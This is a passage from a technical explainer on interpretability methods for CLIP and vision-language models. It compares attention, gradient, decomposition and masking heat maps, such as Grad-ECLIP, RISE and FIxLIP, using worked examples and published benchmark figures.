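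The gains in overlap are large. These are the percentages for CLIP's vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, with the reversed map for comparison:

| Dataset | Plain map | Reversed map | CLIP Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 | 27.87 | 48.00 | 62.41 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 17.36 | 37.36 | 55.78 |
| PASCAL Context | 15.76 | 33.25 | 46.28 |
| COCO 2017 | 9.74 | 26.12 | 35.23 |

Inverting the map alone gives more than half of the improvement on all four datasets, but the rest is still considerable. CLIP Surgery also outperforms MaskCLIP at assigning every pixel of PASCAL Context to a class, scoring 29.3% against 22.4%.

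Most of the benefit comes from the new attention. On PASCAL Context, changing the last layer's attention alone moved the score contrast from −16.73% to 29.13%, and the complete method reached 34.32%. Changing several layers without the second path gave −7.73%, which supports the worry about unfamiliar inputs. The subtraction added only about three percentage points of overlap. Li and colleagues scored only the maps for labels present in the image, so the overlap figures don't show whether CLIP Surgery gives a blank map when the object is absent, which is when stray spots do the most harm.

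### Whether an altered network can explain the original

Zhao and colleagues, whose own method, Grad-ECLIP, uses gradients, object to this family of maps. CLIP doesn't use the last layer's patch vectors to compute its score, so a map of their similarities shows something the score isn't based on. CLIP Surgery also changes the architecture, which in their view makes the explanation harder to interpret. Because all these methods only run the network forwards, they can also highlight a region that played no part in the prediction.

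Li and colleagues maintain that their method explains the original model because they copy every weight from the official CLIP and add no training, whereas some rival methods fit extra layers to new data and may end up explaining those layers instead. This argument works against the rivals, but it is a weak reply to Zhao and colleagues, because what a network computes depends on its operations as well as its weights, and CLIP never compares values with values. If doing so makes the infield bright, we learn that CLIP's weights can pick out the infield. That tells us something about what the model has learned and is useful for segmentation, but it doesn't show that the infield raised the score. High overlap can't show this either, because the model may have relied on the floodlights.

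The subtraction gives better evidence about the original model. Li and colleagues also applied it to the ordinary class token, without changing the architecture, in a task where the model has to name everything in an image. Average precision on PASCAL Context rose from 47.09% to 52.61%. The component that all classes share therefore seems to be present in the scores CLIP normally produces, and not just in the patch vectors it discards.

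### Splitting the score into exact parts

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, leave the network as it is. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, so the class token's final vector is its starting vector plus everything the layers added. What an attention layer adds is itself a sum over heads and patches. The projection is linear and can go inside the sums:

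image embedding = P z_0 + Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i c(i, l, h) + Σ_l P m_l

c(i, l, h) = P · a(i, l, h) · W(l, h) · z(i, l − 1)

In the upper line, z_0 is the class token's starting vector and m_l is what the feed-forward network of layer l adds to it. In the lower line, z(i, l − 1) is patch i's vector as it enters layer l, W(l, h) is the matrix that head h applies to that vector, and a(i, l, h) is the class token's attention weight on patch i. CLIP normalises the final vector before projecting it. The decomposition treats the mean and spread used for that image as fixed numbers, which keeps the sum exact.

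To draw a map, one adds up a patch's terms over all layers and heads and takes the product with the text embedding. Dividing by the lengths of the full image embedding and the text embedding then turns these products into shares of the similarity score. The four patches from the first worked example, with the same two sets of weights for the class token, show how this differs from taking cosines:

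| Patch | Cosine with the text | Share, all weight on the stands | Share, weight on grass and infield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stands | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Grass | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Infield | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Image score | | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The cosines are the same in both cases, but the shares vary with the weights and add up to the score. Subtracting one text's map from another's also gives an exact map of the margin between their scores, again only for the part of the score that passes through the patches.

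In a real model, the starting vector and the feed-forward networks also contribute to the score, but the map doesn't show their contributions. Gandelsman and colleagues tested how much the feed-forward contributions matter by replacing them all with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot accuracy fell by one to three percentage points, for example from 75.25% to 74.12% in the large model. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. These contributions therefore do little to distinguish one image from another, but their average may still be a sizeable part of any one score, so the patch values on a map may not add up to the full score.

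On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, the maps reached an overlap of 54.50%, against 47.47% for the best older method tested and 43.83% for raw attention weights. Before scoring the maps, the researchers subtracted an average map over all of ImageNet's class names, much as CLIP Surgery does. After this subtraction, the patch values add up exactly to the difference between the score and the average class's score, instead of to the score itself.

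The same sum can be grouped by attention head to show what each head contributes. The researchers collected each head's output over many images, along with 3,498 short descriptions mostly written by ChatGPT. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the description along which the head's outputs vary most, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. In the large model, one head's top descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, and other heads specialised in colours, counting or places. A map can also show a single head. In one head that responds to places, the output along the direction labelled "Photo taken in Paris, France" came mainly from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

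An intervention gives some evidence that the labels are right. The Waterbirds dataset pastes water birds and land birds onto water or land backgrounds, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes. Replacing the output of each head labelled as a location head with its average raised the large model's accuracy on its worst group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The huge model, however, improved only from 37.2% to 43.3%. Many heads also have no clear role. The top descriptions for one of them include a precise timekeeping mechanism, the Canadian lakes and a thrilling sports challenge. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* extends the method to CLIP's convolutional encoder, which has fewer heads for the same range of concepts, and finds that each head encodes several. According to *Decomposing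 and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), the formula also needs changing for transformers that restrict attention to windows of the image.

Most importantly, the decomposition leaves out indirect contributions. By the last four layers, each patch's vector contains information from elsewhere in the image. If the model has stored a summary of the scene in a patch of sky, the decomposition attributes that contribution to the sky because the class token took the information from there, even though the pixels that supplied it may be in the infield. The attention weights are also fixed at their values for the complete photograph. Covering the infield would change those weights and every later vector that depends on the infield, so a share of 0.06 doesn't mean that covering it would lower the score by 0.06.

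## Weighting regions by gradients and by masking

The most direct way to find out whether the infield raised the score for "baseball field" is to cover it and recompute the score. Doing this for every part of a photograph takes hundreds or thousands of passes through the network. Gradients give an estimate with less computation, because one forward and one backward pass compute them for every internal feature. But they describe only the effect of very small changes. Removing a feature altogether can have a quite different effect, because the score may not change at a constant rate as the feature is reduced.

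### Grad-CAM on CLIP

To use Grad-CAM with a text, one takes the similarity score S as the output to explain. If f_k(i) is the value of feature k at position i, and there are n positions, then

α_k = (1/n) Σ_i ∂S/∂f_k(i)

M(i) = max(0, Σ_k α_k f_k(i))

The first line averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per feature. The second adds up the weighted features at each position and discards negative totals. Selvaraju and colleagues designed the method for convolutional networks, where the features come from the last convolutional layer. In CLIP's vision transformer, they must come from the second-to-last layer because the final patch vectors don't affect the score.

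The resulting maps are poor. When Zhao and colleagues drew them for 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, the brightest point fell on the object in only 18% of the photographs. They conclude that the layer features of a vision transformer don't suit this kind of method.

Grad-CAM's averaging step probably contributes. If a network pools each feature evenly over all positions before scoring, the feature's gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging loses nothing. In CLIP, the class token draws on some patches far more than others, so the gradient varies. Suppose a feature's gradient is 0.4 at the infield and 0 at three other patches, including the sky, and its value is 0.6 at the infield and 0.9 in the sky. The average gradient is 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives the infield 0.06 and the sky 0.09. The sky comes out brighter even though a small change to the feature there would not affect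 the score.

### Following attention back through the layers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, work with the attention weights instead of the features. Let A be the table of attention weights in one layer and head, with a row for each item that receives information and a column for each item that supplies it. Let ∇A be the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. For every layer, they compute

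Ā = average over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A)

R ← R + Ā R

where ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. R records how relevant each item is to each other item. It starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because before any attention each item contains only its own information. After the last layer, the class token's row of R holds one value per patch, and these values form the map.

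Multiplying by R carries relevance along indirect routes. Suppose the grass patch takes information from the infield in the first layer, with an entry of 0.5 in Ā, and the class token takes information from the grass in the second layer, with an entry of 0.2. The class token's row then gives 0.2 to the grass and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the infield, although the class token never attended to the infield directly. Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition would assign everything to the grass. The rule drops negative entries, so evidence against a phrase is lost, and it tracks how much attention flows between items but not the value vectors that this attention carries.

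The rule works well on an ordinary vision transformer trained to classify images. When Chefer and colleagues removed patches starting with the most relevant, accuracy averaged 17.3% during the removal, against 34.1% with Grad-CAM's ranking. When they started with the least relevant, it averaged 54.6%, against 41.5%. They also give versions for models in which text and image attend to each other. They did not test the rule on CLIP, where it does less well. Zhao and colleagues found its maps for CLIP confusing, with the brightest point on the object in 47% of the ImageNet photographs. They attribute this to CLIP's attention, which concentrates on very few items.

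### Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP combines gradients with the value vectors. Its derivation starts from a layer-by-layer sum like the one in Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition, with z_0 for the class token's starting vector and o_l for the attention output of layer l:

F_I ≈ P(z_0) + Σ_l P(o_l)

P stands for the final normalisation and projection. With both embeddings scaled to length 1, the similarity score becomes a sum of partial scores, one per layer:

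S ≈ F_T · P(z_0) + Σ_l F_T · P(o_l)

This is only approximate. It treats P as linear, and it has no separate terms for the feed-forward networks.

The next step concerns a single layer, usually the last. Its attention output is the weighted sum o = Σ_i a_i v_i of the value vectors. Zhao and colleagues replace the layer's partial score with a weighted sum of the entries (channels) of o, and choose the weights so that the replacement has the same gradient as the original. The best choice is the gradient itself:

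w_c = ∂S/∂o[c]

Substituting the sum for o and changing the order of addition gives one term per patch:

partial score ≈ Σ_i a_i Σ_c w_c v_i[c]

The map could stop there, with a_i Σ_c w_c v_i[c] as the value of patch i. But CLIP's attention weights a_i are so concentrated that such a map looks almost the same as the raw attention. Grad-ECLIP therefore replaces a_i with a "loosened" weight λ_i. This is the match q · k_i between the class token's query and the patch's key, stretched so that the lowest match becomes 0 and the highest 1:

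H_i = max(0, λ_i Σ_c w_c v_i[c])

Grad-ECLIP thus restores some of the attention information that MaskCLIP leaves out. The four ballpark patches show how much the loosening changes. This example uses the value vectors from the first worked example, channel weights w of (0.6, 0.8), and invented matches.

| Patch | Match q · k | Attention weight | Loosened weight | w · v | Map with attention weight | Grad-ECLIP map |
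|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 4 | 0.000 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stands | 12 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Grass | 5 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Infield | 2 | 0.000 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The grass is now quite bright, although only a thousandth of the class token's information in this layer came from it. The infield is black because it has the lowest match, regardless of how well its value vector fits the phrase. After the loosening, the patch values no longer add up to any part of the score.

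Zhao and colleagues also change the network, although they criticise CLIP Surgery for this kind of change to the architecture. CLIP's attention layers have several heads, but for the explanation Zhao and colleagues run the layer with a single head covering all the channels. They prefer the single-head maps because these are more focused, whereas the maps made with the original heads also highlighted the object's surroundings. If the original CLIP does use the surroundings, however, the single-head maps hide this.

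The map still does well in tests. The table gives results for CLIP's vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, using the correct class name as the text. Deletion is the average classification accuracy as the pixels brightest on the map are removed, so lower is better. Insertion is the average as they are added, so higher is better. Both tests run for 100 steps, each removing or adding 0.5% of the pixels.

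| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Brightest point on object | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 12% | 0.012 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18% | 0.011 |
| Relevance rule | 0.336 | 0.361 | 47% | 0.023 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 40% | 0.012 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 58% | 2.942 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89% | 0.017 |

Grad-ECLIP does better than CLIP Surgery on deletion, but their insertion scores are nearly the same, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.374). Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives the whole object nearly the same brightness, so the first deletions often miss the pixels that matter most. Without any spatial weight, Grad-ECLIP scores 0.254 and 0.372, so most of its lead over the other methods comes from the gradients and the value vectors.

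The results are less clear with full captions. Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and measured how often CLIP retrieved the right caption for an altered image. MaskCLIP did slightly better than Grad-ECLIP at deletion (0.152 against 0.155, where lower is better), and the relevance rule did slightly better than Grad-ECLIP at insertion (0.210 against 0.206). Neither difference was significant, and Grad-ECLIP still had the best combined score.

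Adding more layers to an image map made it worse. On the image-retrieval version of the same test, insertion minus deletion fell from 0.033 with only the last layer to −0.183 with the last eight. The same procedure can also rank the words of a caption by tracing the score back to the token from which the text encoder takes its embedding, and eight layers worked best for this.

### Which words and attributes CLIP responds to

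Zhao and colleagues used these maps to study CLIP. To examine how it handles attributes, they took 50 images from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects such as cubes and spheres, and compared the map for a phrase like "red object" with the outlines of the objects the phrase describes.

| Attribute | Cosine between map and outline | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.67 | 0.042 |
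| Shape | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| Material | 0.58 | 0.015 |
| Size | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| Location | 0.28 | 0.011 |

They conclude that CLIP distinguishes colours well, shapes and materials to a limited degree, and size or position badly. This ranking is plausible, and adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the map agreed with the outline. But the cosine between two maps without negative values tends to be high even when the maps are barely related. The correlation, which subtracts the average brightness first, is close to zero even for colour. The results therefore support the ranking of attributes better than the claim that CLIP reliably finds red objects.

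Another experiment compared the map of a phrase with the maps of its words. In 60 MS COCO photographs, adding the maps for words such as "young" and "horse" gave nearly the same map as "young horse", with an average cosine of 0.975 for adjectives and 0.981 for verbs. Multiplying the two maps instead gave 0.787 and 0.723. Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP takes a phrase apart and adds up the matches for its words. However, some of this similarity is built into Grad-ECLIP, because the spatial weights λ_i don't depend on the text, so all maps of one photograph share part of their pattern. Taking the higher value of the two maps at each point gave similar cosines to adding them, 0.962 and 0.974.

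The scores are more informative. When the added word did not fit the photograph, as with "white horse" for a brown horse, the score stayed close to the score for "horse" alone, and the map still highlighted the horse. A bright, well-placed region for "white horse" is therefore poor evidence that CLIP detected a white horse.

For whole captions, Zhao and colleagues computed the importance of the 1,000 most frequent words in the MS COCO captions and compared it with people's ratings of how concrete each word is, on a scale from 1 to 5. More concrete words tended to be more important, with concreteness accounting for 32% of the variation in importance (r² = 0.32). Words for visible things, especially nouns, ranked highest. They found no clear link between a word's importance and how common it is, which counts against the idea that concrete words rank higher because they appeared more often in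 CLIP's training data. But that data is not public, so they counted words in OpenWebText, whose web pages may not resemble image captions. The 1,000 words must also include many grammatical ones, like "of" and "with", so part of the trend may reflect the difference between nouns and function words rather than between concrete words and abstract ideas such as freedom.

### Covering parts of the image

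Masking doesn't require the network's internal values. The simplest version, occlusion, slides a blank square across the photograph and records how far the score falls at each position. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a 64 × 64 pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, this gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions, and each requires a pass through the image encoder. The text encoder runs only once, since the text stays the same.

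The size of the square limits what occlusion can find. A small square may cover only part of an object and leave enough for the model to recognise it. A large one covers the surroundings as well as the object. The filling also affects the result, because a blank patch has edges and a shape that the model may interpret. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain background that a classifier labels a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained.

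RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues propose, covers many places at once and at random:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep each cell with a probability of one half.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cut out a mask at a random offset.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, so that the dropped cells fade to black, and compute the score.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and average the masks with the scores as weights.

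For N masks M_j, with p the average value of a mask, the importance of pixel x is

H(x) = (1 / (N p)) Σ_j S(image × M_j) · M_j(x)

This estimates the average score over the masks in which the pixel stays visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many masking methods into one framework, notes that this reading ignores the soft edges, where a pixel is only partly visible. The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks and avoids masking single pixels, which can change a network's output erratically.

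Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one convolutional classifier and 8,000 for another, ResNet50. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 and 0.662 for the sliding square. RISE's maps can be noisy, especially when the objects in a photograph differ in size.

Zhao and colleagues found that RISE gave the worst maps on CLIP of all the methods they illustrated. They judged it only from examples, because it was too slow to include in their measured comparison. It took 6.24 seconds per image, nearly 380 times as long as Grad-ECLIP.

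A likely reason is that the formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel instead of the actual number. With 4,000 sharp-edged masks, the actual number typically differs from the expected 2,000 by about 1.6%. If every masked image scores around 0.25, this alone shifts a pixel's value by about 0.004. A region that adds 0.01 to the score when kept has a value only 0.005 above the average, so the noise is about as large as the signal. Subtracting the mean score of all the masked images from each score before weighting removes most of this noise without running the model again.

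### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose CLIP compares a photograph of two dogs with the word "dog", and the background has no effect on the score.

| Visible dogs | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.30 |
| Left only | 0.29 |
| Right only | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Covering either dog alone lowers the score by only 0.01, although covering both lowers it by 0.10. If covering a lead on the ground lowered the score by 0.02, the lead would appear twice as important as either dog. A gradient can understate the dogs' importance in the same way. If the score varies smoothly between its values for both dogs, each dog alone and neither, its slope at the full photograph is also 0.01 for each dog, because the other dog already provides nearly everything the model responds to.

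The example separates two meanings of importance. A region is necessary to the extent that the score falls when it alone disappears:

necessity(R) = S(whole image) − S(image without R)

It is sufficient to the extent that the score rises when it alone is visible:

sufficiency(R) = S(only R) − S(nothing visible)

| Region | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Right dog | 0.01 | 0.09 |
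| Both dogs | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each dog is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary. The opposite occurs when a model needs both the bat and the ball to recognise baseball, so that each is necessary but neither is sufficient. A single brightness per region cannot show both how sufficient and how necessary that region is, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits every heat map, including theirs.

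RISE mixes the two. In the example, the average score with the left dog visible is (0.30 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.295, while the average over all four combinations, which is the value a background pixel gets, is 0.27. The dogs stand out by 0.025, so random masking finds them where the sliding square barely does. The map still doesn't reveal that one dog can replace the other. To see that, one has to compare the effects of removing them separately and together:

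0.30 − 0.29 − 0.29 + 0.20 = −0.08

This quantity is the interaction between the two regions. It is negative when they duplicate each other, positive when they work only together, and zero when their effects simply add up. Computing it for every pair of 196 patches would require masking 19,110 pairs, and masking two patches would rarely remove two dogs. If someone already suspects which regions duplicate each other, outlining them and masking them as a group takes far less computation.

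### Importance that belongs to a word and a region together

The image and the text also interact. The similarity score is a product of their two embeddings, so a region contributes only in combination with the words. For the caption "a dog beside a car", a map of the whole score shows that the dog and the car both matter, but not which word goes with which region. Each number in the invented tables below is the amount that one word-region pair adds to the score.

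| A model that tells them apart | Dog region | Car region |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| "car" | −0.02 | +0.12 |
| Total on the map | 0.10 | 0.10 |

| A model that does not | Dog region | Car region |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| "car" | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Total on the map | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two models would produce the same heat map. Separate maps for "dog" and "car" would explain the scores of those single words, not the score of the caption.

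Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, compute such a table for any two-encoder model with gradients. They begin with an image a, a caption b and two neutral inputs: a black image r_a and a text r_b made only of padding tokens. The quantity they divide up has the same form as the interaction between the dogs:

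S(a, b) − S(r_a, b) − S(a, r_b) + S(r_a, r_b)

They then move in a straight line from the neutral input to the real one and average the gradients along the way. Because the two encoders don't influence each other, this can happen separately for each. For the image encoder, J^a_ki is the average effect of input feature i on entry k of the image embedding. For the text encoder, J^b_kj is the same for text feature j. The contribution of a pair is

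A_ij = (a − r_a)_i · (Σ_k J^a_ki J^b_kj) · (b − r_b)_j

Adding up the features that belong to the same patch and the same word gives one number for each patch-word pair. The numbers for one word form a heat map of the image, and the numbers for one region show how much weight each word gets. Apart from the error of averaging over 50 steps, all the numbers add up to the four-part expression above. They add up to the score only if the three scores with neutral inputs are close to zero. If a caption scored 0.30 with its photograph and 0.18 with the black image, and the padding text scored 0.17 and 0.16 with the same two images, the numbers would add up to 0.11 instead of 0.30. Anyone using the method can compute and report the three neutral-input scores.

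Averaging along the path helps. When a caption mentioned an object in an MS COCO photograph, the brightest patch lay inside that object's box in 79.0% of cases with OpenAI's CLIP. A simpler gradient method for pairs reached 54.6%, and multiplying the final patch and word embeddings directly reached 21.4%.

Moeller and colleagues also looked at photographs with at least two kinds of object, each appearing once. The contribution of a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The contribution of a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%, so a mismatch often lowers CLIP's score for the caption. When the researchers replaced one object in each of 100 MS COCO captions with a wrong but plausible one, the score fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the contribution of the replaced word and the original region.

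The match varies widely between objects. In a version of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of web images, on average 92% of the positive contribution for "sheep" fell inside the box, but only 7% for "snowboard", and "baseball bat" was also among the weakest. Further training on MS COCO, still using only captions, raised the median across objects from 49% to 71%.

Moeller and colleagues then sorted the worst cases by hand, about 200 for each of three models. Around half came from scenes whose contents usually appear together, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices. If the contribution for "baseball bat" spreads over the player and the field, the model may be using them. But the method assigns contributions to vectors in the second-to-last layer, so the spread may also come from earlier layers mixing information across the image. The researchers warn against treating their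 results as guaranteed faithful explanations.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, reach the pairs by masking. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and words, keeping each with probability p, and computes the similarity score for every combination. It then looks for the formula

score ≈ e_0 + Σ_i e_i + Σ_ij e_ij

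that fits these scores with the smallest squared error. The sums run over the visible patches and words, and over the pairs they form. The numbers e_ij are called weighted Banzhaf interactions, after an index from the theory of cooperative games, which divides the result of a team among its members. They cover pairs of patches and pairs of words as well as mixed pairs.

For the two dogs the fit is exact, with e_0 = 0.20, e = 0.09 for each dog and −0.08 for the pair. For an ordinary heat map, each patch's value is its own number plus p times the sum of its interactions. With p = 0.5, each dog gets 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, which is the average of its effects with the other dog visible (0.01) and hidden (0.09). With p = 0.7, each gets 0.034. A higher p keeps the masked inputs closer to normal photographs and captions, and also moves the map from sufficiency towards necessity.

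Masking takes less computation than it might seem to, because the model encodes images and captions separately. Encoding 2,048 masked images and 1,024 masked captions takes 3,072 encodings and gives 2,097,152 similarity scores, the number Baniecki and colleagues use per explanation. The number of pairs of patches or tokens is a harder limit. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs the researchers keep only the 72 most important items and their 2,556 pairs.

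One test of whether the methods connect words with the right regions uses an image made of four photographs and a text that names the objects in them. The score is the share of interactions with the right sign, which is positive inside the named object and negative elsewhere.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Moeller and colleagues' method | 0.73 | 0.92 |
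| FIxLIP, all versions | 0.78–0.83 | 0.81–0.86 |

Grad-ECLIP's result with four objects is true almost by definition, because the method gives each region a single value and the test requires a different one for each word. The result confirms that a heat map for a long caption can't be divided among the words afterwards. Moeller and colleagues' method did best here but poorly when Baniecki and colleagues deleted and inserted patches and words in order of importance. Baniecki and colleagues suspect that this is because it leaves out the effects of single patches and words, and of pairs within the image or within the text. FIxLIP did best in that test, which is unsurprising because it is fitted to scores from inputs masked in this way.

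In one of their examples, the table of pairs showed that the strongest interaction for a photograph was between the token "doll" in the text and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". A heat map for the whole caption could have highlighted that patch, but it would not have shown that CLIP was matching letters. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same framework to a two-encoder model for biomedical images, where matching text to letters printed on a scan would be a serious problem.

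### Choosing between the methods

Grad-ECLIP is a sensible start for a short phrase and one photograph because it takes a fraction of a second. Covering the few brightest regions of its heatmap, first one by one and then together, checks whether the score depends on them and takes only a handful of extra passes through the model. For a caption with several objects, a method for pairs is worth the extra computation.

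| Method | Access needed | Cost per image | What a bright region means | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Features and gradients of one layer | One pass forwards, part of one back | It contains features that, averaged over the image, raise the score | Bright spots in the background |
| Relevance rule | Attention weights and their gradients in all layers | One pass forwards, one back | Attention that raises the score leads from it to the class token | Scattered maps on CLIP |
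| Grad-ECLIP | Queries, keys, values and gradients of the last layer | One pass forwards, part of one back | Its value vector raises the score and its key matches the class token's query | Brightens patches the model hardly used |
| Occlusion | Scores only | 441 passes with a 64-pixel square and steps of 8 | Covering it alone lowers the score | Misses regions that duplicate each other |
| RISE | Scores only | 4,000 to 8,000 passes | The score is higher on average when it is visible | Noise, especially with raw similarity scores |
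| Second-order attributions | Gradients of both encoders | 50 steps per encoder, each with gradients for every entry of the embedding | Together with the chosen word, it raises the score compared with neutral inputs | Ranks regions poorly for deletion |
| FIxLIP | Scores for masked images and texts | About two million scores from a few thousand encodings | With the chosen word, it adds more than the two add separately | Misses effects that need three or more items |

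## Maps for models that answer in words

The methods described so far divide up a similarity score, which a multimodal language model doesn't produce. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability, so anyone drawing a map has to choose which tokens to explain.

Some tokens depend mostly on earlier tokens. Once the model has written "baseball", the next word may be "field" almost regardless of the photograph, so a map for "field" alone would show little even if the model had recognised the place from the image. To explain the whole answer, one can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives the log-probability of the answer. One can also compare the answer with a rival, much as with CLIP, by using the log-probability of "baseball field" minus that of "football pitch" as the target.

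The language model can also answer some questions without using the image. Invented numbers show what this does to a map:

| Question | Answer | Probability with the photograph | Probability with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sport do people play here? | "baseball" | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| What colour is the grass? | "green" | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The photograph adds 0.75 to the probability of "baseball" but only 0.04 to that of "green". A map for "green" therefore has almost nothing to explain, yet after min-max scaling it would be as bright as the map for "baseball". Repeating the question with a plain grey image reveals how little the photograph contributes to an answer. A good benchmark score does not rule out this problem. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, question how far such scores reflect reliance on visual evidence.

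### Attention from the answer to the image

The map that takes the least compute uses attention weights. For each token of the answer, it plots the weights that the attention heads give to the visual tokens at those tokens' positions in the image. This requires a single forward pass and no gradients.

An attention map depends on which layers and heads are used to make it. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) combines all of them to show which parts of a chart a model attended to for each token of its answer. Attention rollout instead multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to follow indirect routes, which amplifies noise in deep networks. Other methods use a single layer. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a method that needs no attention weights, tested each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-4B,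 a small open model. Layer 15 agreed best with where the model pointed when asked to locate something, and the last layer did worse. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that attention moves from the text to the image across the layers, and that the deep layers focus on the relevant evidence. The best layer evidently varies between models, so a layer number reported for one model is a poor guide to another.

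A more selective approach is to choose individual heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) scored heads by how well their attention matched the object that a phrase described, then masked the 20 best heads in each of four models. The models became much worse at finding the described object, while masking random heads did far less damage. This test is needed because a head can attend to the right place without the model relying on it. Finding such heads requires images with marked objects. When *AnswerMap* tried to pick heads separately for each example, without a labelled set, the maps were no better than noise.

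Even with a careful choice, much of the attention may land on visual tokens that have nothing to do with the text. *AnswerMap* attributes this finding to Kang and colleagues' *See What You Are Told* (2025) and calls these tokens sinks. A common explanation for sinks is that attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to take from the image still has to put its weight somewhere. A large weight then does little if the value vector it multiplies hardly affects the answer, as in this invented example:

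| Visual token | Attention weight | Effect of its value vector on "baseball" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky (sink) | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Infield | 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.30 |

The attention map would make the sky eight times as bright as the infield, although the infield contributes more than seven times as much.

An experiment in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) supports this account. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions about ImageNet photographs and reduced the attention that chosen heads paid to the image. They measured how far the probability of the target class fell, then subtracted the fall for an unrelated photograph to correct for general damage to the model. The result was 0.125 for the heads they were testing and between −0.001 and 0.025 for several comparison groups, including sink heads and random sets of 200 or 400 heads. The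 sink heads' attention to the image therefore contributes little to the model's answer, but an average over all heads includes it.

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, found that visual attention is consistently biased towards the border of the image. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models with people searching a scene. Maps built from the attention weights of Qwen and Gemma matched the human maps less well than the models' written answers did. A poor attention map can therefore come from a model that has located the object correctly.

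Attention sometimes marks the image regions that matter to an answer. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a trained component for picking out image regions. Masking the regions it attended to most cut accuracy on V* Bench, a visual question-answering benchmark, from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking equally many random regions left it at 77.7%. The effect is smaller in ordinary models. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, although the sharpness of the attention hardly predicted whether an answer was correct. Rollout also does surprisingly well in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026). On a set of visual puzzles it scored 0.622 for insertion, against 0.617 for VTRACE, the method the paper proposes. On MMStar, another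 benchmark, VTRACE scored 0.726 and rollout 0.681.

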